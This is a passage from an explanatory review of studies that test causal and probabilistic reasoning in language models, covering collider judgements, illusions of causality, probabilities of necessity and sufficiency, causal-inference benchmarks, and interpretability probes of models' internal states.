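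Dettki and colleagues also changed the prompts in three ways. They replaced the variable names with strings of ten random characters, such as "u8jzPde0Ig". They added irrelevant text, either mock Latin or sentences from one of the other stories. They asked models to think step by step before giving a number.

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same pattern of answers in all eight combinations of these changes. It did better than most models did in the placeholder experiment in *Caliper*, perhaps because the collider prompts still state every causal link and require no arithmetic with given figures. Smaller and older models were less consistent. Irrelevant text weakened explaining away in many of them and made them violate independence more often, especially when they answered directly.

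A chain of thought usually helped the weaker models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did not explain away without one, and using one raised the correlation between its answers and people's from about 0.34 to 0.85, about as high as any model reached. The effect on the stronger models was small and sometimes negative. GPT-4o and o3-mini explained away slightly less, and Claude 3.5 Haiku violated independence more. No people answered the versions with random names or irrelevant text, so we don't know whether people would have done better than the models on them.

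Models share some human tendencies. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* describes a 2024 experiment by Keshmirian and colleagues in which people rated a causal link as stronger when it was the second step of a chain than when it stood alone. Models did the same if the researchers let them answer with enough randomness.

### Better logic or poorer common sense?

The fitted numbers suggest why models explain away more. Dettki and colleagues measure rule-following by averaging the two strengths and subtracting the background. For the three sets of assumptions in the table, this gives 0.7, 0.98 and 0.1, respectively. A high score means the stated causes nearly always work and almost nothing else produces the effect.

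Most models scored higher than people, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored close to 1. A few scored lower than people when they answered directly, but matched or slightly exceeded them when they used a chain of thought. So models generally make less allowance than people do for causes that the story doesn't mention.

On a favourable reading, the models are better at logic than people. They treat the description as complete and avoid the error of treating independent causes as linked. But real societies can have high mobility for many reasons besides urbanisation and a lack of religion. Someone who puts the chance at 1% when both causes are absent may be applying the rules of a puzzle where common sense would serve better. A doctor who reasoned this way would be too quick to rule out illnesses that weren't on a given list.

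The collider task can't distinguish between these readings, because the prompt leaves open whether to consider other causes, and people and models may have interpreted it differently. Dettki points out that a low background is not always best, since some tasks call for uncertainty about unmentioned causes.

The slider may also have influenced the students, but it probably explains little of the difference. It started at 50, which could have kept their answers near the middle, whereas models wrote a number. The students' average answers covered a range of 66 points, compared with 95 for GPT-4o, but stretching them to GPT-4o's range would raise the students' explaining away only from 0.09 to about 0.13.

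Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, tested everyday questions without stated rules. They split each of 105 COPA questions about effects into two pairs of events, giving 210 pairs. For example, one question gave the pairs "a drought occurs and the crops perish" and "a drought occurs and the water becomes contaminated". For each pair, 25–30 people rated how likely the second event was, given the first. Eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated each pair 30 times.

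The models mostly agreed with people when an outcome was very likely or very unlikely. They rarely gave answers in the middle of the scale, although people often did. Noise in the human answers alone does not explain this difference, because when a new group of 30 people rated 30 of the pairs, their averages had a correlation of 0.98 with the original averages. Raising reasoning effort from low to high did not significantly change any model's median answer on the same 30 pairs.

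These results support the less flattering interpretation, since the models gave extreme answers even when there were no puzzle rules to follow. Kamath and colleagues read 100 of the models' chains of thought and found that the models considered alternatives in 90 of them. For example, after a premise about a flat bicycle tyre, one model wrote that the owner might replace the tube or go to a shop instead of pumping the tyre up. If the written reasoning is a fair guide, the models considered such alternatives but gave them little weight.

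The human ratings are not necessarily correct, since nobody counted how often droughts contaminate water, and people may have been too cautious. People also disagreed most about the outcomes they rated as moderately likely on average. Thirty answers from one model are not equivalent to answers from 30 people with different experiences. Combining the eight models' answers brought them closer to people's, but a clear gap remained.

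### A pattern that models could have learned

A good fit to a causal network shows that a model's answers are consistent with one another, but not how the model produced them. Explaining away is a standard topic in probability textbooks, which often illustrate it with a burglar alarm that an earthquake can also set off. Giving the variables random names prevents a model from recalling facts about alarms, but the model could still recognise two causes with a shared effect and give the usual answers.

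A model could also get most of those answers by applying simple logic and answering 50% whenever it had no information. In the middle column of figures, ten of the 11 are within a percentage point of 0, 50 or 100. Only the remaining figure, a 67% probability of one cause when the effect is present and the other cause is unknown, takes some calculation. Following such rules would still count as causal reasoning in a modest sense, because the answers depend on how the causes are connected, but it would show little about how well the model handles uncertainty.

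Models follow some rules of probability much better than others. One familiar rule is that two things together can't be more likely than either one alone. In a well-known experiment, many people broke it by judging that a woman called Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports that five models broke this rule on 0–10% of 50 items. It also tested a less well-known rule, that a probability should move steadily in one direction as evidence for it builds up. On 96 items, the models' answers moved the wrong way 27–47% of the time.

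If models worked out their probabilities from a coherent picture of the situation, we might expect them to follow both rules about equally well. The difference suggests that training may have specifically taught them the famous rule. But the second test may also be more sensitive to noise, because a small random change can reverse the order of two similar answers.

*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested another rule, the law of total probability, which in the street example combined the chances of a fall on wet and dry roads into an overall chance of 2.8%. Seven leading models differed about 4.5-fold in how well they obeyed the law. Their persistent violations occurred on particular items, were unrelated to the length of their reasoning, and tended to accompany less accurate answers. A model that explains away correctly may therefore still give inconsistent probabilities elsewhere.

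A more demanding test would use a collider in which explaining away is wrong. Suppose an effect occurs only when both causes are present. Anyone who sees the effect then knows that both causes are present, so learning about one should leave belief in the other at 100%. A model that had learned to explain away whenever two causes share an effect would lower its answer to about 50%. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* lists causes that work only in combination among the cases still to be studied.

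### How much the way of asking matters

All these comparisons assume that the number a model writes fairly measures its judgement, but the number also depends on how researchers ask for it. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested 15 model set-ups on everyday scenes. Each scene had one added fact that made a statement more likely and another that made it less likely. These facts work like supporters and defeaters, although the statements are not always about causes.

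The answers moved in the right direction by an average of 16 to 29 points, so the answers given after one added fact were 32 to 58 points from those given after the other. When the prompt introduced the fact with "Someone said that" instead of "Here is something else you learned", the average movement shrank by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the 15 set-ups. It is sensible to give hearsay less weight, but in several set-ups the new wording also made more answers move the wrong way. We can't tell whether the answers moved far enough, because the people who labelled the facts recorded only the direction in which the answers should move.

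Jhang also asked models for five estimates with weights and averaged them. This made answers of at most 5% or at least 95% less common in every set-up, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. Some of the models' extreme answers may therefore come from having to name a single number. But averaging also made most set-ups less responsive to the new fact, by nearly 14 points in the worst case.

Making a model's answers less extreme can make them less accurate. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) used Kamath and colleagues' items, told models that an outcome had happened, and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for five estimates increased the error of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b by almost 11 points but reduced that of Claude Sonnet 5.5 by about 4. In another experiment, asking for weights on the estimates increased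 the error on problems about updating a probability by 2.75 points. Using those weights in the average, rather than ignoring them, changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so the increase came from the request for weights rather than from how the estimates were averaged.

A model's probability judgements can also depend on whether it answers related questions together or separately. Jhang asked models for the probability of a single statement and of that statement combined with another. In four set-ups, asking the questions in separate prompts rather than together raised the combination's probability, relative to the single statement's, by 2.3 to 3.4 points. The models in the collider studies also answered each question separately.

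None of these experiments used the collider task, but they give an idea of how large such shifts can be. Dettki counts a difference of more than 5 points between two answers as a violation of independence, and people's explaining away is only about 9 points. A change in format could move a model above or below either figure. It is less likely to account for the whole gap between people's 9 points and the 49 that the table's strictest assumptions imply.

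## Numerical causal questions with a known answer

For some causal questions, researchers can calculate the correct number and measure how far a model's answer is from it. They could not do this for the collider questions, which have no single correct number, so they could only compare a model's answers with each other or with people's answers.

### When the right strength is zero

Suppose 30 of 40 patients recover after taking a remedy, and 30 of 40 similar patients recover without it. The recovery rate is 75% in both groups:

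Eells: 0.75 − 0.75 = 0

Cheng: (0.75 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 0

Suppes's and Good's measures are also zero. The probability-raising formulas often give different values for a real cause, but they give the same value here, so researchers can score an answer without choosing a formula. Researchers must still assume that the two groups are alike. If doctors gave the remedy only to the sickest patients, equal recovery rates would suggest that it helped.

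Psychologists call this a null contingency. People who see such records often conclude that the remedy works, a mistake known as the illusion of causality. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, tested three models for this illusion with 1,000 sets of medical records, each covering 20 to 100 patients. The records involved 100 pairs of treatments and illnesses, of four types: invented names (the medicine "Glimber" for the disorder "Drizzlemorn"), placeholders such as "Medicine Y", alternative medicine such as acupuncture for back pain, and established drugs such as paracetamol for fever.

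Each record showed whether the patient had taken the treatment and whether they had recovered. The model then rated the treatment from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective), with 50 meaning "quite effective". Carro and colleagues repeated every question ten times.

| Model | Mean rating | Median | Standard deviation | Answers of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.7 | 75 | 11.4 | 0% |
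| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 50 | 19.7 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 50 | 23.7 | 20.5% |

Even Gemini gave the right answer, zero, only about one time in five. Carro and colleagues suspect that these zeros reflect erratic ratings more than a rule for rejecting useless treatments. A rating slightly above zero would be defensible, because 80 patients are too few to rule out a small benefit. But someone who averaged all the effects consistent with the records in the example above, counting harmful effects as zero, would answer about 4.

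The models rated invented names and placeholders no lower than the other treatments, and if anything slightly higher. What they had read about individual drugs therefore can't explain the illusion, since it should have made Glimber score lower than paracetamol, but a general association between medicine and recovery might. A high rating for paracetamol isn't clearly a mistake, because there is plenty of other evidence that it reduces fever.

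The models may also have answered a different question. In the example above, a model that reported only the recovery rate among patients who took the remedy would answer 75. The order of the records may also have affected the answers. One set in the paper begins with 13 patients who took the medicine and recovered, and ends with 13 who took it and did not recover. Carro and colleagues leave the effect of order to future work.

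They conclude that their results support the view that models reproduce causal language without understanding it. That conclusion seems too strong, because the prompts told the models to give a number and no explanation. To find that the contingency was zero, a model had to sort up to 100 patients into four groups and compare two rates without writing out any steps. The experiment shows that these 2024 models judged poorly under those conditions, which could be due to weak counting as easily as to a weak grasp of causes.

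### The same illusion in people

People also tend to rate the effectiveness of useless treatments above zero, especially when most patients recover anyway. But Carro and colleagues did not test people and consider earlier human experiments too different for a fair comparison.

Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, compared nine models with people on related tasks, using 100 people per task. In one task, participants read about two animal communities and chose a teammate from one of them. The larger community had 18 good deeds and 8 bad ones, and the smaller had 9 and 4, so the share of good deeds was 69% in both. People chose the smaller community 46% of the time, compared with an average of 15% for the models.

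Choosing the larger community isn't necessarily an error. Suppose someone starts out thinking good and bad deeds are equally likely, and we represent this by adding one imaginary deed of each kind to each community. The estimated share of good deeds is then 19/28, or 68%, for the larger community and 10/15, or 67%, for the smaller. The larger community's estimate is slightly higher because there is more evidence about it.

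This explanation does not apply to a variant of the task in which Mai and colleagues reduced the larger community's good deeds to 16, so that the smaller community was better with or without the imaginary deeds. GPT-5.2 still chose the smaller community only 31% of the time. The gap between the communities was small, though. When they were equal in size and the gap was wider, GPT-5.2 chose the better one 71% of the time.

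These choices concern correlations between a group and its behaviour. A third task was directly about causes and used two ambiguous stories. In one, a surge of emails came before a promotion decision. People and models rated how strongly the events were connected on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "uncertain". People averaged 4.34, the nine models 5.37 and GPT-5.2 6.24. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered their average, but it remained 11% above people's.

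Nobody can calculate the right rating for such a story, so 4 is a reasonable neutral point, not a known answer. The models responded to evidence. GPT-5.2's average rating fell to 2.55 when one story put the promotion decision before the emails and the other story had a similar change. When records in the stories directly confirmed the connections, its average rose to 6.98, only slightly above its average for the ambiguous stories.

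### The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

A number can also describe what a cause contributed in particular cases. The probability of necessity (PN) applies to cases where both the cause and the effect occurred, and is the chance that the effect would not have occurred without the cause. The probability of sufficiency (PS) applies to cases where neither occurred, and is the chance that the cause would have produced the effect. If E with a subscript is what would happen to the effect when someone sets the cause, then:

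PN = P(no E<sub>¬C</sub> | C and E)

PS = P(E<sub>C</sub> | ¬C and ¬E)

The woman who stepped on a banana peel on a wet road and fell had a 25% chance of falling even without the peel, so PN is 75%. To calculate PS, we consider walkers on a wet road who met no peel and stayed upright. They all had a steadiness of at least 10, and a peel would have made those with a steadiness below 40 fall, so PS is 30/90, or 33%. This equals Cheng's causal power for the peel on a wet road.

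If the cause never prevents the effect, researchers can calculate both from observations and interventions:

PN = [P(E) − P(E | do(¬C))] / P(C and E)

PS = [P(E | do(C)) − P(E)] / P(¬C and ¬E)

Without that condition, even a perfect experiment may not determine them. A remedy that cures some patients and harms equally many gives the same trial results as one that does nothing, but only the remedy that does nothing has a PN of zero.

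### Divisibility by six

González and Nori (2024), in *Does Reasoning Emerge?*, avoided this problem by using mathematical rules, which fix the answer to every counterfactual. Their simplest example is the question of how much a number's divisibility by 3 contributes to its divisibility by 6. Of the numbers from 1 to 400, 133 are divisible by 3, and 66 of these are also even and therefore divisible by 6.

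No number could be divisible by 6 without being divisible by 3, so the intervention that removes divisibility by 3 leaves none:

PN = (66/400 − 0) / (66/400) = 1

If every number were divisible by 3, the 200 even numbers would all be divisible by 6. At present, 267 numbers are divisible by neither 3 nor 6:

PS = (200/400 − 66/400) / (267/400) = 134/267 = 0.50

González and Nori calculated these two values from GPT-4's answers instead of asking for them directly. They asked it about each number, first as it is and then supposing that it was or wasn't divisible by 3, and put the answers into the formulas. This gave a PN of 0.984 and a PS of 0.505. An error on about one number in 400 would be enough to produce either difference from the correct value.

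GPT-3.5 answered the direct questions almost perfectly, but its error rate on the counterfactual ones exceeded 25%. The direct question for 10 is whether it is divisible by 6, which a model can answer correctly from familiar arithmetic. The counterfactual question is whether 10 would be divisible by 6 if it were divisible by 3. The correct answer is yes, because 10 is even, but a model that ignores the supposition will answer no. Ignoring it would give the wrong answer for 17 of the numbers from 1 to 50, so a model that often did this could have an error rate like GPT-3.5's.

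That is good evidence that GPT-3.5's direct answers did not depend on a rule it could apply flexibly. It is less clear that this was a failure of causal reasoning. The number 10 can't be divisible by 3, so a model might reject the supposition, as it might reject the premise of an anti-commonsense question. The results are also dated, since the newest model tested was GPT-4. Even GPT-4 did not match the true values on the other problems, which included a puzzle about sharing candies at a party.

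### Small errors and hidden ones

PN can exaggerate a model's mistakes. Only 16.5% of the numbers are divisible by 6, so if a model wrongly says that 5% of numbers would still be divisible by 6 without being divisible by 3, the formula gives:

PN = (16.5 − 5) / 16.5 = 0.70

With 20% wrong, the result is −0.21, which can't be a probability. González and Nori got similar results when they added random errors to the true answers. An error rate of 5% produced estimates between 0.5 and 0.9, and a rate of 20% produced negative ones. They argue that error rates alone would therefore overstate a model's grasp of necessity. But the size of the shift depends heavily on how rare the effect is, so a low PN doesn't mean most of the model's answers were wrong.

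Averages can also hide mistakes. Suppose a model answered that odd numbers, instead of even ones, would be divisible by 6 if they were divisible by 3. Of the 267 numbers used to calculate PS, it would say yes for the 133 odd ones and no for the 134 even ones. Every answer would be wrong, but the implied PS would still round to the correct value, 0.50.

*Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (Hüyük, Xu and colleagues, 2024) therefore checks necessity and sufficiency case by case and counts how often the model is wrong, which gives its inconsistency rates. *RE-IMAGINE* measured these rates on 50 school mathematics problems. OpenAI's o1 did best, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama models were among the worst.

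### Do the quantities agree with one another?

A model's causal estimates should also be consistent with each other. *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues, 2025) tests this with the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), the share of all cases in which the effect would occur with the cause but not without it. For a peel on a wet road, PNS is 40% − 10% = 30%.

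Their test extends the candy puzzle to eight people. Xinyu is happy if she gets at least seven candies, Ara is happy if Xinyu is happy or if he gets at least seven, and so on down to Yasmin. All of Xinyu's influence on Yasmin passes through Celine. Suppose Xinyu's happiness decides Celine's in 50% of candy distributions, and Celine's decides Yasmin's in 40% (invented figures). Xinyu's happiness must then decide Yasmin's in:

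0.5 × 0.4 = 20%

Maasch and colleagues prove that PNS multiplies in this way when all influence passes through such a bottleneck, no cause prevents its effect, and there are no hidden confounders.

A model whose answers imply 50%, 40% and 20% is right and consistent. One whose answers imply 60%, 50% and 30% is wrong but still consistent, which suggests a steady bias. If the answers imply 50% and 40% for the two steps but 35% for Xinyu's effect on Yasmin, the steps are right but the model has failed to combine them. An accuracy score for each quantity would not distinguish these failures.

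The researchers again calculated the quantities from yes-or-no answers, making 1,000 estimates of each. They counted a model as right if at least 90% of its estimates were within 10% of the true value. Of seven models, only o1 was both right and consistent. None of the other six produced a single estimate of Xinyu's effect on Yasmin that was within 10% of the true value.

GPT-4o's failure was the most informative. After two worked examples, its answers about the separate steps multiplied to roughly the right total over 95% of the time, but its answers about Xinyu and Yasmin implied a different total. Similarly, on stories told in reverse order, its direct answers had often contradicted the causal graph it had extracted. Some of its written solutions to the candy puzzle left out a cause, and others stopped partway along the chain.

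The Llama models sometimes failed simply because they handled the numbers badly. For most models, errors also grew with the number of people between the cause and the effect. A longer chain requires more causal steps, but it also gives a model more chances to make an ordinary mistake.

### Separating arithmetic from causes

Scores on questions about the probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) have risen since the first tests. In *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), which introduced the CaLM test, GPT-4 averaged 14.5% on PN questions and 12.6% on PS questions. Dai and colleagues later gave GPT-5.4-mini 100 questions of each type from their own test, and it scored 31% on PN and 40% on PS. Because the two tests contain different questions, the figures don't measure progress precisely.

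Dai and colleagues' other question types suggest that arithmetic accounts for much of the difficulty:

| What GPT-5.4-mini had to calculate | Correct |
|---|---|
| Probability of one event | 62% |
| Difference between two observed probabilities | 39% |
| Average effect of an intervention | 58% |
| Probability of necessity | 31% |
| Probability of sufficiency | 40% |

The first two types require no causal reasoning, yet the model got more than a third of the first type wrong and most of the second. It did no better on the difference between two observed probabilities than on PS. We therefore can't conclude much about causal reasoning from a PN score of 31% unless we also know how the model does on non-causal calculations of similar length.

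*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) lets language models write and run code, so the computer does the arithmetic. A program generates a hidden structural causal model, tabular data from it and a story that describes the causes. The language model must estimate an effect or another quantity, sometimes with an uncertainty range, or say that the information isn't sufficient. The harder of the two exams has 200 tasks, many with noisy measurements. The table shows averages over three runs for six of the twelve language models. Numerical error is relative to the scale of each quantity, and lower is better.

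| Model | Right on yes/no questions and on when to abstain | Median numerical error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.4% | 0.155 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.4% | 0.125 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 83.9% | 0.140 |
| GLM 5.3 | 73.0% | 0.121 |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.0% | 0.437 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 47.4% | 1.022 |

GPT-6 Astra did best on the labels, but GLM 5.3 had the smallest typical error on the numbers, so neither score can replace the other. All twelve models recovered the causal diagram from the story almost perfectly. Changing the story and the variable names made little difference to the results, which is evidence against recall as the main source of the answers.

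The models were worse at assessing how much could be inferred from the data. Their 95% ranges contained the true value less than 95% of the time. In three-quarters of the misses, the estimate was about right but the range was too narrow. Models that answered nearly every answerable question correctly still abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones.

The most common reasoning error was to claim that the data were enough to estimate an effect when they were not. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Soil permeability affects both irrigation and erosion, but nobody has measured it. An analyst could use the subsidy to estimate the average effect of irrigation by assuming that the effect is the same on every field. The story doesn't state this, so the correct response under the test's rules is to abstain. Analysts often make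 such assumptions, so some of the models' errors may reflect common practice more than confusion about causes.

### Known answers and everyday causes

None of these tests measures causal commonsense very directly. González and Nori's example tests reasoning about a definition, because divisibility by 3 is part of what divisibility by 6 means, not a cause of it. The candy puzzle has causes, but its rules replace what a person knows about why party guests are happy. The stories in *CausalDS* are more realistic, but the equations behind them are invented, so a model has to estimate the strength of each cause from the data.

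For most everyday pairs of events, nobody knows how strongly one causes the other. The 31% risk of falling on a peel on a dry road in the street example is correct only by stipulation. Finding the real figure would require counting falls among similar walkers with and without peels, and the answer would change with the shoes, the pavement and the age of the peel. PN and PS would also require an assumption about what would have happened to each walker in the other condition.

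Randomised trials have measured the size of some real causal effects, including those of many medicines. But researchers usually publish those results, so when a model gives the right number, that number may have been in its training data.

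## What the models' internal states show

When a model answers a causal question wrongly, we can't tell from the answer alone whether it lacks the information it needs or has the information but fails to express it. For models that anyone can download, researchers can also examine the numbers the model calculates before it answers. A language model processes a prompt in a few dozen layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every word. The model calculates the next word from the last layer's hidden state for the final word of the prompt.

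A right answer is ambiguous too. A model can get a yes/no question right by luck, by a habit of saying yes, or by recalling a causal association that happens to agree with the facts in the prompt. *Causal Tongue-Tie* arranges the possibilities in a table:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer readable in the hidden state | The model has the information and expresses it | The model has the information but doesn't express it ("causal tongue-tie") |
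| Answer not readable in the hidden state | The model is right without the information (a "causal parrot") | The model lacks the information |

A "causal parrot" that recites "smoking causes cancer" must have that answer in its final hidden state, because it calculates its words from that state. But it has not derived the answer from the facts in the prompt. Anti-commonsense questions help to distinguish derived answers from recalled ones.

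### Reading an answer that the model doesn't give

*Causal Tongue-Tie* tested eight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, plus a ninth as a further check, on 80 anti-commonsense items from CLadder. Each item had two versions, one asking whether A causes B and the other whether B causes A, and the study recorded the model's hidden state at the end of each prompt. A linear probe then classified each question as matching or reversing the story's causal direction, based on whether a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state was above a threshold. The probe learned its weights only from stories that agree with common sense and was applied unchanged to the anti-commonsense ones.

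| Model | Probe right | Spoken yes or no right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 96.9% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.4% | 50.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 98.1% | 48.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.4% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 50.0% |

The paper's claim that the models' stated answers rely on everyday belief is doubtful. A model that followed everyday belief should do well on the commonsense stories, but Qwen 7B got only 54% of those right, compared with 50% of the anti-commonsense ones. Several models seem instead to have leaned toward yes or no regardless of the story. Qwen 1.5B answered yes to all 80 questions, which gives a score of 47.5%. Qwen 72B answered yes to 93% of them and Qwen 32B to only 19%.

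Changing the answer format gives the best evidence that models have causal knowledge their answers don't always show. In a version of the test where the right answer was always yes, Qwen 7B said yes only 18% of the time. When the choice was between "A causes B" and "B causes A", Qwen 7B and Mistral chose the right direction every time, and Qwen 14B did so 95% of the time. The right direction seems to have always been the first option, but a preference for the first option can't fully explain these results. When the options were "Yes, A causes B" and "No, A does not cause B", Qwen 7B chose the first option, which was correct, less than 40% of the time.

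The models' answers may also reflect a different meaning of "cause" from the one in the answer key. In the paper's opening example, the story stipulates that smoking prevents lung cancer, and the model answers "no" while the probe reads "yes". The probe's result has the right direction, since smoking does affect cancer in the story, but it is also correct to deny that smoking *causes* cancer when it prevents it.

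### What the probe may have picked up

The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, is unlikely to work out the answers to 97% of these questions and then give only 35% of them. In Qwen 7B, a probe could already tell the directions apart with 99% accuracy on commonsense stories after about four of its 28 layers, which leaves little room for a long deduction.

A simpler explanation is that the probe detects whether the question names the two events in the same order as the story. This would be enough to identify a reversed question without any calculation using the story's probabilities. The paper describes its direction label as "partly confounded with question format".

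The table's two columns may measure different tasks. With 80 prompts, accuracy moves in steps of 1.25 points, so the probe could not have scored 96.9% or 99.4%. Both scores fit 160 prompts, which asking each question in both directions would produce. The scores for the models' stated answers fit 80 prompts, 38 of which had yes as the right answer. It seems the models had to answer CLadder's questions, while the probe only had to recognise a reversal.

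The controls rule out only some shortcuts. In one, the researchers gave each pair of events a random label and trained the probe on those labels. A probe that could only guess would score about 50%, but this one scored 64–69%, probably because 13 of the 31 kinds of event pair appeared in both the training and test stories. The probe trained on the real labels still scored more than 30 points higher, so recognising familiar pairs explains only part of its success.

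A probe trained on one wording of the questions also did much worse on others. Across five wordings, including a passive one and a Chinese one, it averaged 67% accuracy on wordings it had not been trained on, and in some cases it did no better than chance. On CounterBench, where the variables have made-up names, the CLadder probe scored only 51–61% when it used layer 16, but 84–91% when it used layer 24. This suggests that later layers may represent direction more generally, although the researchers picked layer 24 after seeing these results.

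On an earlier set of stories, a probe had wrongly identified a causal link in all 20 cases where two events merely shared a cause. The researchers therefore wrote harder stories, called hard negatives, to check that the probe tracked causes and not just correlation. In some, two events only shared a cause or only occurred together. In others, the wording suggested a causal link that the evidence contradicted. A probe on Qwen 14B was right on every new story.

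But the model's answers were also right every time, so these stories show no gap between the information in its internal states and its answers. A failed probe doesn't show that a model lacks the information. When the researchers left two of the six kinds of story out of the probe's training in one variation, the probe's accuracy on one of them fell to 8%, while the model still answered all of those questions correctly.

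### Removing, moving and copying the signal

Even a perfect probe would show only that a model's hidden state contains the information, not that the model uses it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes inferring use from a probe as a confusion between the levels of Pearl's hierarchy. A probe establishes an association between a hidden state and an answer, like the one between the barometer and the storm. The claim that the state produces the answer is about intervention, because it implies that changing the state would change the answer.

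*Causal Tongue-Tie* reports three interventions on the last layer of Qwen 7B. The first removed the direction in the hidden state (a combination of its numbers) that differs most between a question and its reversal. Across 30 pairs of questions, this reduced the difference between the model's next-word predictions within a pair by 96%. Removing a random direction left the difference almost unchanged, and removing one taken from nonsense stories reduced it by 32%.

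This result is not very surprising, because the researchers chose the direction that captured the main difference between such pairs, and removing it should make the model treat the two questions alike. They also tried a method designed to erase everything a linear probe could use to identify the label. This reduced the difference between the model's predictions for the two questions by only 22%, so most of that difference may come from information the probe doesn't use.

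The second intervention moved the hidden state along this direction, towards the values typical of commonsense stories, and left the rest of the state unchanged. Accuracy changed by at most 2.5 points. This gives no sign that the direction controls the answer, although with 80 questions the experiment could have missed an effect of up to about 10 points.

The third intervention was activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. For each of 42 questions that Qwen 7B had answered wrongly, the researchers replaced the model's final hidden state with the one from a commonsense question it had answered correctly. In most pairs, the two questions had the same type of causal graph.

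| State copied in | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|
| The question's own state | 0 of 42 |
| Own state plus the average difference between the pairs | 8 of 42 (19%) |
| State from a random question | 13 of 42 (31%) |
| State from a matched commonsense question | 24 of 42 (57%) |

The paper concludes that the copied state carries enough information to correct more than half of the errors. But after the last layer, the model only converts the state into probabilities for the next word, so a final state copied from another question must produce the answer the model gave to that question. The 57% doesn't show that the model had the right answer to the original question, because it may mean only that the two questions had the same right answer in 24 of the 42 pairs. Copying a state into an earlier layer would be a better test, because the model would still have to combine it with the rest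 of the prompt.

### Do other studies find unspoken answers?

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap on a task that doesn't involve causes. When a model chose the wrong value from about 50 candidates, a probe on its last layer still recovered the right one 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. A crude cue such as word order is less likely to explain the probe's success here than in a choice between two directions. Models can evidently contain an answer that they fail to give, but this result doesn't show how often that happens with causal questions.

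*METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points to a different problem, in which the model fails to pick up the evidence. The test has 4,145 short texts, each with three five-option questions, one each about a stated cause, an intervention and a counterfactual. Qwen3-4B scored 87%, 53% and 43% respectively, while people scored 96%, 93% and 91%.

The researchers marked the relevant evidence in 500 of the texts and estimated how strongly that evidence influenced the model's processing of its chosen option. For correct answers, the average influence was 0.169 on questions about stated causes, 0.114 on interventions and 0.110 on counterfactuals. For wrong answers, the figures were 0.125, 0.094 and 0.099. The model therefore seems to have relied less on this evidence for the harder questions, whether or not it got them right.

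This conflicts with the idea that models absorb the evidence but fail to say what follows from it, though differences between the tests may partly explain the conflict. CLadder's stories state the direction of each link outright, while intervention questions in *METER* require working out what would follow from something new. The influence scores are also only estimates, and a weak influence can still be enough. Repeating the evidence as a separate part of the prompt raised accuracy by only 2.5 points on interventions and 4.6 on counterfactuals. We might expect a larger gain if overlooked evidence were the main problem.

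### Abstract structure and familiar content

A model might also contain a general representation of a causal situation but rely mostly on something else. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 46 models and 142 people short everyday scenarios about causes, movement and position. In one, stew is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The stew should get colder, but less than 1% of people chose that answer. When coffee replaced the stew, 79% chose "colder". Models made many of the same errors.

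The researchers then looked at attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other words in the prompt. For each scenario, they made three changes that affected the right answer, such as replacing "north" with "south", and three that didn't, such as replacing a painting with a mountain. They patched one head at a time and found that models had some heads that responded to the structure of the situation and others that responded to its content.

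Switching off the attention heads that responded to content made the models' answers less accurate and much less like people's. Switching off the heads that responded to structure also made the answers less like people's, but had a smaller effect than switching off random heads. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that models and people both handle everyday causes largely by matching patterns, although both can represent abstract structure.

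This is better evidence than a probe can provide about what the model uses, because the researchers changed the model and its answers changed. But the heads that respond to content tend to be in earlier layers, so switching them off may interfere with reading the prompt, which any method of reasoning requires. The effect on accuracy was also much weaker than the effect on similarity to people. The most accurate models in the study, DeepSeek-R1 (90%) and GPT-5.2 (87%), resembled people less, and the researchers did not examine their internal workings.

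Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, traced how two older models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, use the words "so" and "yet". A model should complete "John studied hard, so he was" with "able" to pass the exam, and with "unable" if "yet" replaces "so". The researchers replaced hidden states from one sentence with those from the other. Doing this at the word "so" or "yet" changed Llama's answer only in the early and middle layers. Doing it at the end of the prompt began to change the answer around layer 15 of 32. Llama apparently uses the connecting word early, and its answer is determined by the middle layers.

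The causal marker clearly affects the answer, but the task requires little knowledge of causes. To make it harder, the researchers included sentences that pair "so" with "unable", such as "She breaks rules, so she was unable to join the team". A model could still answer correctly by using only the marker and whether the first half of the sentence sounds good or bad. The test set had only 30 manually checked examples.

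Small networks trained on a single task can do something closer to causal calculation. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) found that such networks can learn to predict what would have happened under different conditions. According to the paper, they do this by copying information from the prompt and estimating the rule that connects the variables. The question about the woman who slipped on the peel calls for a similar method, but nobody has shown that a chatbot answers such questions this way.

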